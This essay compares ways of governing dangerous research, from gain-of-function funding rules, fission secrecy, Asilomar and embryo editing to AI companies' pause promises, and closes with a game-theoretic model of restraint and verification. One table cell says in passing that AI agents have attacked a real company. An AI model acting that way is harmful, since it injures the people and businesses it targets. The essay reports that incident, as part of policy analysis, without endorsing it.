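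Officials first argued about publication. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals omit details that would let others repeat the work. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper abroad. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year, until January 2013. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared by June. The board could reverse its decision to withhold the details, but nobody could have withdrawn the details once they were published.

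The government then used its power as the main funder of the research.

| Date | Measure | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015 | extra review of risky work on 15 pathogens and toxins | scientists with federal funding |
| October 2014 | pause in new funding for work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | the same; the government asked everyone else to stop voluntarily |
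| December 2017 | end of the pause, and a new review by the health department | projects the department was thinking of funding |
| May 2025 | suspension of "dangerous" gain-of-function projects | scientists with federal funding |
| July 2026 | ban on funding for seven kinds of outcome, with any pathogen | the same, plus reporting duties for their institutions |

The 2014 pause stopped about twenty projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let roughly half of them continue. The review that replaced the pause examined only a handful of projects over the next few years. After COVID-19, the Biden administration wrote broader rules, partly out of concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules took effect,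 President Trump ordered agencies to replace them within 120 days. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that, for example, make a pathogen more transmissible, help it resist vaccines or drugs, or revive an extinct one, if the experiments could have serious consequences for society. If a project might produce such a result, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who come across a prohibited result by accident must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

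These penalties give the government influence over research it doesn't pay for, since few universities could survive without federal grants. Institutions that take the money must check all their life-science research and report once a year on dangerous projects funded by other sponsors. But they don't have to stop those projects, and a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The U.S. government concedes that ending the research would require a new law.

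A 2022 experiment showed the limits of this approach. Boston University researchers combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the resulting virus killed 80% of infected mice. NIH officials learned of it from news reports. The university said it did not have to tell the agency because it had paid for the experiments itself. It also said that the original strain killed every mouse. The 2026 policy might have required the university to report such work, but would not have forbidden it.

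The policy also exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. American scientists may therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus, but they face restrictions once they propose to make it.

Scientists objected to the policy for different reasons. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for tighter controls, said it could be anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American microbiologists' society said the policy would hinder the response to future outbreaks. The suspension has already stopped some work with little apparent connection to pandemics. Huxiu counts 40 projects halted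 since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The projects stay suspended until the agencies write detailed rules and set up the review board.

Collingridge expected a technology's effects to become clearer as people used it. This has hardly happened with gain-of-function research. Scientists still disagree about whether its benefits justify the risk, because a pandemic that starts in a laboratory would be rare, and years without one prove little. They also cannot tell how many vaccines would have arrived later without the research. Officials who wait for better evidence about a rare catastrophe may get it only when one happens, and meanwhile more laboratories and careers come to depend on the research.

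### Whether institutions act on warnings

A smaller accident can ease both halves of the dilemma, because it supplies evidence and frightens people into accepting a restriction. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but the funding pause followed within about four months. The White House could act quickly because it controlled the money, and the pause affected only a few laboratories.

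COVID-19 was a much larger test. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what the pandemic implies for a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the economy over several years rather than suddenly. By one definition, world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. People often expect a slow takeoff to be safer because institutions would have time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem.

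Krakovna argued that governments had all three opportunities before and during the pandemic and mostly wasted them. They had dealt with SARS, but COVID-19 could spread from people without symptoms, so the lessons did not carry over well. Western countries had at least a month's notice while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock protective equipment or expand testing. Many people were still calling the danger overblown in March 2020. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

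Critics replied that COVID-19 was a poor guide to a slow takeoff, because it confronted governments with many new problems within weeks, whereas a slow takeoff would give them years to try a bad policy, notice that it was failing and change it. They added that AI companies employ specialists who understand their systems, so some decisions would not depend on the equivalent of a health ministry. Krakovna accepted that the rushed response in 2020 was a better guide to a takeoff lasting months. For a slow takeoff, she thought the relevant evidence was how poorly governments had prepared before 2020, despite years of warnings about coronaviruses.

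This is the more persuasive part of her argument. Governments cannot blame haste for their poor preparation, and masks and tests were cheap compared with a pandemic. But the same governments did well with vaccines, which they had prepared for. Researchers had worked on coronavirus vaccines and on messenger RNA for years, and Britain authorised a vaccine in December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

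In a later review of her essay, Krakovna thought governments had responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, which gave her some hope. She also pointed out that COVID-19 might have come from a laboratory, yet had led to no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research. The United States has since made such an effort, but it took more than five years, and the origin of the virus is still disputed. The delay suggests that a warning may take effect only when politicians who already care about it take office.

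AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases to see whether people ever act decades before a danger arrives. It scored cases from 0 to 10 on features such as how far ahead people acted, how complex a prediction they needed, and how little feedback they had while working on a solution. The benchmark was the physicist Leo Szilard's effort to keep early nuclear research from Nazi Germany, which scored 7.24. None of the new cases scored higher, and the closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria.

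AI Impacts found no clear example of the kind it was looking for, although six cases seemed worth further study. This is weak evidence that early action fails, because the researcher spent only about half an hour on each case and the criteria were very strict. Cases lost points if people could learn from their mistakes, as they could in nearly all of them. The results fit the idea that successful preparation usually involves some practice on smaller versions of the problem. They don't show whether preparing for advanced AI will be unusually hard or will offer more practice than people expect.

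One of the six cases, the post-quantum cryptography project Open Quantum Safe, has since become more impressive. When AI companies found weaknesses in existing encryption in 2026, replacements were available because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers.

### The case for waiting

Preparation of that kind does little damage if the forecast is wrong, but a law can do much more. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80–90% in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, but opposed most proposals to regulate AI in advance. His main reason was path dependency, the tendency of early choices to limit later ones.

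Ball sees several ways legislators could choose badly. They might concentrate on rogue AI when the greater danger is a few companies with enormous power. They might regulate models by training compute when they should regulate the companies. They might suppress open-weight models that could have kept power more widely spread, or hand control to an agency that the industry later captures. He says governments can take small steps now but not ambitious ones, because nobody yet knows what kind of business AI will become.

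Compute thresholds go out of date quickly, which supports Ball's argument. But his own record suggests that the wait need not be long. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but the next year he supported its successor, SB 53, after seeing what new reasoning models could do. He also backs rules that would be useful in many futures, such as screening DNA orders.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes the possible damage in a series of short stories. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities but must instead fix a minor flaw in face recognition because an outdated law requires it. In another, a regulator refuses computing power for harmless safety research while approving large requests from defence contractors, whose applications fit its forms. In a third, a strict American ban sends researchers to less careful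 countries. In the last, a licensing law destroys open models and leaves a few companies running the economy.

The stories are illustrations and don't show how often such things happen. But the halted tuberculosis projects are a real case in which a rule against one danger stopped research on another. Regulators can reduce this risk by defining what they forbid as narrowly as the blinding-laser protocol does, but a narrow rule is more likely to miss the danger it was written to prevent.

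Governments may also abuse the powers they gain, or keep them. Some opponents of strict controls on AI chips argue that the controls would give dangerous power to whoever ran them. Unlike uranium, chips have countless ordinary uses, so inspectors would have to watch many ordinary businesses and might help an authoritarian government entrench itself. Past uses of emergency powers provide some support for this concern. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. In March 2020, Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. Parliament revoked that power in June but made it easier for the government to declare a similar emergency later, which the government did. Even the short-lived order against Anthropic in 2026 left the US government with a lasting say in the company's releases.

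### Expiry dates and reversible rules

Legislators can limit some of these drawbacks by giving a power an expiry date. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 set most of its temporary powers to end after two years and required a vote in Parliament every six months. Nearly all of those powers ended on schedule.

The record in the United States is more mixed. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which kept an expiry date, was secretly being used by the government to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, and when the provision came up for renewal in 2015, opponents got Congress to end the bulk collection. An expiry date gives critics an advantage when it arrives,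 because the power lapses if legislators do nothing, but it does not guarantee that the power will end.

It can also end a rule that people still need. Since 2007 the Department of Homeland Security had inspected American plants holding chemicals that terrorists could use. In July 2023 the programme lapsed because the Senate did not renew it in time, although nobody had shown that the danger was over. The department lost the power to inspect the plants or check their workers against the terrorist watch list. Legislators can avoid this by requiring a review and a vote on a fixed date but letting the rule continue in the meantime, although critics of the rule then lose much of the advantage that automatic expiry gives them.

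Collingridge wanted decisions to be easy to correct, so he recommended developing technology in small steps, keeping it flexible and spreading decisions among many people. Mistakes then do little damage, and people learn from them quickly. This approach suits most uses of AI. It fails when a single mistake is irreversible, as releasing a mirror bacterium might be, but even then institutions can revise the rules by trial and error. If a ban on mirror ribosomes turned out to be unnecessary, governments could lift it, and the ban would have delayed drug development by some years.

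Institutions can also adopt rules mainly to gather information. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These requirements restrict companies very little, which is partly why a sceptic like Ball could support them. They also shorten the time until the evidence convinces people. But reports prevent harm only if somebody has the power to act on them.

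An early restriction needs more evidence the more harm it would do if the fears proved mistaken. A five-year ban on building mirror cells would do almost no harm, because nobody expects to be able to build one for at least ten years. A five-year ban on training more capable AI models would deprive companies of their main source of growth and delay whatever those models might have contributed to medicine and science. Supporters of the AI ban need much stronger evidence, and they have to persuade people who are already making money from the technology.

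## Rules that scientists set for themselves

Researchers can restrict their own work long before a legislature has enough evidence to act. A community norm is a rule that people in a field hold one another to, whether or not the law requires it. For example, a journal editor enforces a norm by rejecting a paper because the experiment broke the field's safety rules. A law binds everyone in a territory, including people who reject it, and courts can enforce it. A company's promise binds only the company, which can usually withdraw it by publishing a new policy. Nobody can repeal a community norm alone, but the only penalties for breaking it are those that colleagues are willing to impose.

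Scientists can be quick to notice a danger in their field, agree on a response and enforce it. They often notice it first because they know which experiments they and their rivals plan to do next. A few dozen people who know one another can reach a decision by letter. They can enforce it because editors choose what to publish, reviewers decide who gets grants, and a scientist with a bad reputation struggles to find collaborators. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) argues that people overlook these means of enforcement because they equate governance with regulation, when it includes everything that shapes and steers a technology. But scientists have a conflict of interest, since those who would have to stop usually gain the most from carrying on.

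### Secrecy about nuclear fission

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms. He feared that it would lead to bombs, so he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was "too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

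News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" In a memoir published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

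By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction just possible. The physicists sent their results to the journal *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Days later, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back. Their group then proposed a wider scheme in which physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Prominent British physicists, Niels Bohr, a rival group in Washington and the editor of *Physical Review* agreed to take part.

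Frédéric Joliot, who led the French team, refused in early April. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews:

- Joliot believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away.
- The request came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group, and he doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact.
- If others published first, his team might lose both the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power.
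- A press release had wrongly reported that Americans had already announced his team's discovery, so the secret seemed to be out.

On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Three German scientists wrote to their government about it, in two separate letters, and a British physicist warned his own. Joliot's refusal had been enough to end the plan to withhold results, and he had refused partly because he expected others to break it.

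A second attempt to keep sensitive fission research out of print succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. He had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had careers to make. When he asked the US government's uranium committee to impose secrecy that April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then organised a committee to which editors sent papers that might be sensitive. Its members circulated the papers by post and told the editors which to hold back. Authors could expect to publish later with the original date. Within weeks of starting the arrangement, Breit had stopped nearly all sensitive American publication on fission, a year and a half before the United States entered the war. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth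 Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and very successful.

### What the secrecy cost Germany

The best-known withheld result was about carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon that industry already produced by the tonne, might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but agreed after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked too.

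In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. Germany pursued heavy water instead and never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure for graphite might have corrected the Germans' mistake and conceivably changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data, in millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom absorbs a neutron. The value is about 3.2 for pure carbon, 4.1 for the graphite in the first American reactor and 7.7 for Bothe's German graphite. Bothe's figure of 9.2 was therefore too high, but he was right that the material was poor. It contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified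 the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it rejected graphite in February 1942, and thought it practically impossible to make purer carbon. The Americans made it with unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and the highest priority in the war economy.

Werner Heisenberg had already predicted almost exactly the figure that Fermi withheld, so the secrecy also hid less than it seemed to. An American measurement might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for pure graphite in 1940, but their shortage of good coke was a bigger obstacle than not having the figure.

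Other results were hard to keep from rivals too. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that might split as easily as the rare form of uranium. Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. But in June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the process. In July Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested in a secret German report that a reactor could produce a new explosive element. Withholding papers could also reveal that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, inferred that the United States was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

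### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a planned experiment. She would join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). Berg was outraged at first, but he consulted friends and colleagues, could not convince himself that the risk was zero, and halted the work that December.

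Berg's restraint alone could not have lasted, because by 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a much simpler way to make recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), and soon almost any biologist could do it. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In their letter, which appears in a presentation published by NIH (2022), they conceded that nobody had yet established any hazard.

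The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, called on scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or joining their DNA to that of animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The group had no legal power, but it included the people most likely to do the experiments, and they were giving up their own lead.

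The moratorium lasted until a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, in February 1975. About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, spent three days arguing over how to resume the research. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their research hurt someone, which frightened many of the attendees. The next day the conference overwhelmingly approved recommendations to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the lab, and scientists would not do the most dangerous work.

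NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of laboratory security, from ordinary benches to sealed rooms, and banned a few experiments, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Anyone with NIH funding had to comply, which covered most academic biologists. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants because in 1980 he used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's permission.

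As experiments continued without accidents, NIH relaxed the rules. A looser version took effect in January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Scientists had adopted the moratorium in 1974, about a year after their first joint warning, and the federal guidelines followed two years later. The community norm covered those two years, when officials had no rules ready.

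### Whether the usual story is true

People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can foresee a danger and prevent it. Grace (2015) tested this claim in *The Asilomar Conference*, using published histories and interviews with two organisers, including Berg, and two outside observers. MIRI, which published the study, noted that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions.

Grace found that the central events happened as they are usually described, but the conference probably did not prevent a disaster, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this in 1975. The precautions may have been sensible anyway, since even a small chance of an epidemic can justify a delay of some months. They also improved general laboratory safety, which had slipped as people with no training in handling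 microbes entered the field.

It is harder to say what would have happened if the danger had been real. The weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers thought. Scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky, and Pollack admitted he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Some participants thought nobody should ever constrain science, and many wanted to settle the matter before politicians did. Grace therefore doubts that the group would have shut down a large part of the field on worrying but inconclusive evidence. Such a decision would have required far greater sacrifices from its members than the moratorium did.

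The organisers also kept biological weapons and human gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that they had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore thought the meeting succeeded because of this focus. They may be right, but consensus is easier to reach when a meeting avoids the hardest disagreements. Leaving out weapons mattered because the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use the new techniques.

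The public had little say either. The attendees included journalists, but only one bioethicist, a handful of lawyers, and few experts in public or environmental health. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT until a board of mostly non-scientists had reviewed it. The board let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that consulting the public need not have led to a ban.

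*Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, which describes discussions at a follow-up meeting, points out that the 1975 approach equated safety with keeping organisms inside laboratories. That approach therefore offers little guidance on organisms that people release on purpose, such as a genetically modified crop or a microbe designed to clean up polluted soil.

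### Editing the genes of future children

Changes to an embryo's DNA can pass to all of the resulting person's descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had done so anyway. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV.

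Scientists almost unanimously condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment. He lost his university post, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. BioNews' *from nuclear bombs to nuclear genomes* recounts that the affair also led to calls for an international moratorium. One call, published in *Nature* in March 2019, had eighteen signatories, including Paul Berg.

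The scientific community had failed to stop He even though several of its members knew about his plans. These included at least three researchers at Stanford and a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies and learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. They expressed doubts to He in private, but none of them alerted the public. Colleagues may notice a breach before any regulator does, but they must be willing to report it, and this field had no agreed place to do so. The most severe punishment came from a court rather than from the scientific community.

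Investors began to test the norm again in 2025. The record so far is mostly one of small companies with large ambitions:

| Company | Known plans and money | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | correcting disease genes in embryos | closed after about four months |
| Bootstrap Bio, California | editing embryos to prevent serious disease | stopped work in late 2025 |
| Preventive, California | $30 million, from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI | says it is still doing preclinical research |
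| Origin Genomics, New York | repairing disease genes in embryos | testing its technology in cells in September 2026 |

The closures are poor evidence that the norm worked. The two companies blamed money and internal conflict, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable editing. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told WIRED that she had returned investors' capital and was starting another company (*Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*). *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (Stein, 2026) reports that the new company, Origin Genomics, hopes to show that the benefits of editing outweigh the risks.

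American law is a firmer obstacle. Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing trials that involve edited embryos, so nobody can lawfully run one. Companies are looking for ways around this. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved (Center for Genetics and Society, *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*).

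Scientists no longer agree. In May 2025, three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. But Paula Amato, a former president of the American fertility doctors' society, said she would "welcome" a privately funded effort (Center for Genetics and Society, *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). In June 2026, after researchers announced that they had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, some scientists feared the work could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*).

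NIH has little power here, partly because Congress has since 1996 forbidden federal spending on research that destroys human embryos. Scientists in this field have therefore had to find private money. NIH could punish Cline by taking away grants, but it cannot do that to scientists it does not fund.

### Five factors from six cases

Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, examines when private groups restrain a technology with little help from government. Loke collected 20 possible cases from internet searches, the academic literature and colleagues' suggestions, and spent an hour or two rating each for its similarity to AI. Six made the final list: the fission secrecy, Asilomar, and attempts at self-regulation by biology journals, synthetic biologists, DNA suppliers and nanotechnology researchers. Loke judged the first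 two the most successful.

Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- a risk that people find vivid and plausible
- a prospect that the government will regulate if nobody else acts
- a small field
- support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers
- support from respected scientists

These factors are plausible, but six cases are too few to establish them, and four or five of the six involve biology. The choice of cases is a bigger weakness. Loke looked for efforts that took place, so the study includes no field in which scientists saw a danger and did nothing. If small fields with respected leaders usually do nothing, this method would not reveal it. Loke also rated the factors knowing how each case turned out, and described the ratings used to pick the cases as uncertain and highly subjective.

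The fission case also shows that not every factor is necessary, since the US government told the physicists to regulate themselves and made no threat to step in. Joliot's refusal showed that a small field doesn't guarantee agreement.

The table applies the five factors to the cases above and to the companies that train frontier AI models.

| Factor | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Embryo editing, 2026 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
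|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid risk | Strong: a war with Germany | Strong: a planned experiment with a cancer virus | Moderate: one notorious breach | Strong: AI agents have attacked a real company |
| Threat of regulation | Weak | Strong | Already in force in many countries | Moderate: several bills, and one order to withdraw models |
| Small field | Strong | Strong | Moderate: many laboratories have the basic skills | Strong at the frontier, weak a year behind it |
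| Gatekeepers | Strong: journal editors | Strong: journals and NIH | Moderate: regulators and clinics, but not federal funders | Weak: companies fund and release their own work |
| Respected scientists | Strong once Fermi agreed | Strong, with some dissent | Divided | Divided |

On this count, AI companies look fairly well placed to restrain themselves. They are weakest on gatekeepers, who did most of the enforcing in 1940 and 1976.

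### Promises by AI companies

AI researchers have imitated the biologists. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both supported it, but their organisations became fierce competitors.

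In March 2023, the same institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company is known to have stopped. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched an AI company that year. Berg's letter had eleven signatories, but they could halt much of the relevant work by halting their own, whereas most of those who signed in 2023 were asking other people to stop.

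Companies have preferred to make promises about what they would do later. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. The Seoul promises came closer to a community norm, because the companies made them together. But each company chose its own limits and judged whether it had reached them, and no outside body could penalize it.

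In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally and promised instead to publish safety goals and regular reports on risk. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that commitments to pause made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. His argument is reasonable if a pause by one company would only hand the lead to a less careful one, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the original promise. A promise to stop is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as it came to have more to lose.

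Critics responded to the change by trying to damage the company's reputation. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

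The statement came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its reputation mattered more than usual. But the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings without agreeing that anyone should pause, and a norm needs agreement on that too. Singling out one company may also teach the others to promise less, since a developer that never offered to pause cannot be accused of breaking that promise.

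### When money and rivalry are large

If people weigh only costs and benefits, a scientist or company will keep a norm when

gain from breaking it < chance of discovery × penalty from colleagues

Berg's colleagues had little to gain from breaking the moratorium. They might have published some months earlier, but other biologists would have noticed the paper, and the NIH could have ended their careers. An AI company that broke a moratorium might gain a leading product worth billions of dollars. Outsiders cannot easily see what it is training, and its investors and customers may reward it for going faster. If one company stopped for six months in 2026, its closest American rivals would have far more than enough time to catch up, and Chinese developers, who trail by about seven months on average, would have nearly enough.

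Companies sometimes follow voluntary rules even when they have commercial reasons not to. Grace found that companies followed the recombinant DNA guidelines more carefully than most universities did, although they were not required to. They feared lawsuits, could afford the safety equipment, and lost little time by using it. In software, researchers who find a security flaw usually tell the maker privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing. Rival companies follow this practice because the delay is short and each of them will someday need the same courtesy. AI companies have behaved similarly when they had to give up little to do so. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected organisations, and both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the weaknesses that their models found in encryption.

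Norms that delay or modify profitable work seem much easier to keep than norms that end it. The physicists of 1940 could expect to publish eventually, and the biologists of 1974 went back to their experiments within a year. An open-ended pause in frontier AI training would require developers to give up more than either group did.

AI developers could create some of the gatekeepers they lack. Loke notes that large drug companies pressed DNA suppliers to screen their orders, and banks or hospitals could refuse to buy models that a developer had not let outsiders test. Employees have power too, because a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, which it did within days. Employees have never used that power on the same scale to demand a pause,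 and many of them own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind.

A developer could also promise to stop only if its rivals stop too. This would answer Kaplan's objection, and the developer would give up nothing until its rivals agreed. But each company would need to know that the others had stopped, and several of them could keep training in data centres that their competitors cannot inspect.

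## Rivals, cheating and verification

Governments have the same problem as the AI companies, but if they trust the wrong rival they may lose a war, not just market share. This is why Vinge thought that forbidding superhuman machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. Whether he is right depends on what a country would gain by cheating, how likely it is to get caught, and how much it fears the technology.

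### The restraint game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide in secret whether to restrain their work on a dangerous technology or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, and so does B by the same reasoning. Both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Vinge's claim is correct for any technology that fits it.

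Now suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheat who gets caught ends up with 1 instead of 4, so racing against a restrained rival is worth on average

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*

Restraint is worth 3, which is more than cheating is worth if *p*, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, is above one third. Inspectors can miss most cheats and still keep the agreement stable. But if winning the race is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*p*, and inspectors have to catch at least 78% of cheats.

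A shared fear of disaster works differently. Suppose both countries believe that any race could end in a disaster that would hurt both, so each subtracts 2 from its payoff in every outcome where either races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Even without inspectors, neither country now wants to race if the other restrains, because the payoff is 2 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, so the result depends on trust. With these numbers, A should restrain if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If only A is afraid, B still prefers to race, and A races too because it expects this.

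Fear of disaster also makes inspection easier. If each country subtracts only 0.5 for the risk of disaster, inspectors need to catch one cheat in six instead of one in three. And if a second racer doubles the danger, so that each country loses 2 when one races and 4 when both do, A gets −3 by joining B's race and −2 by staying out, so A should stop even though B is going ahead.

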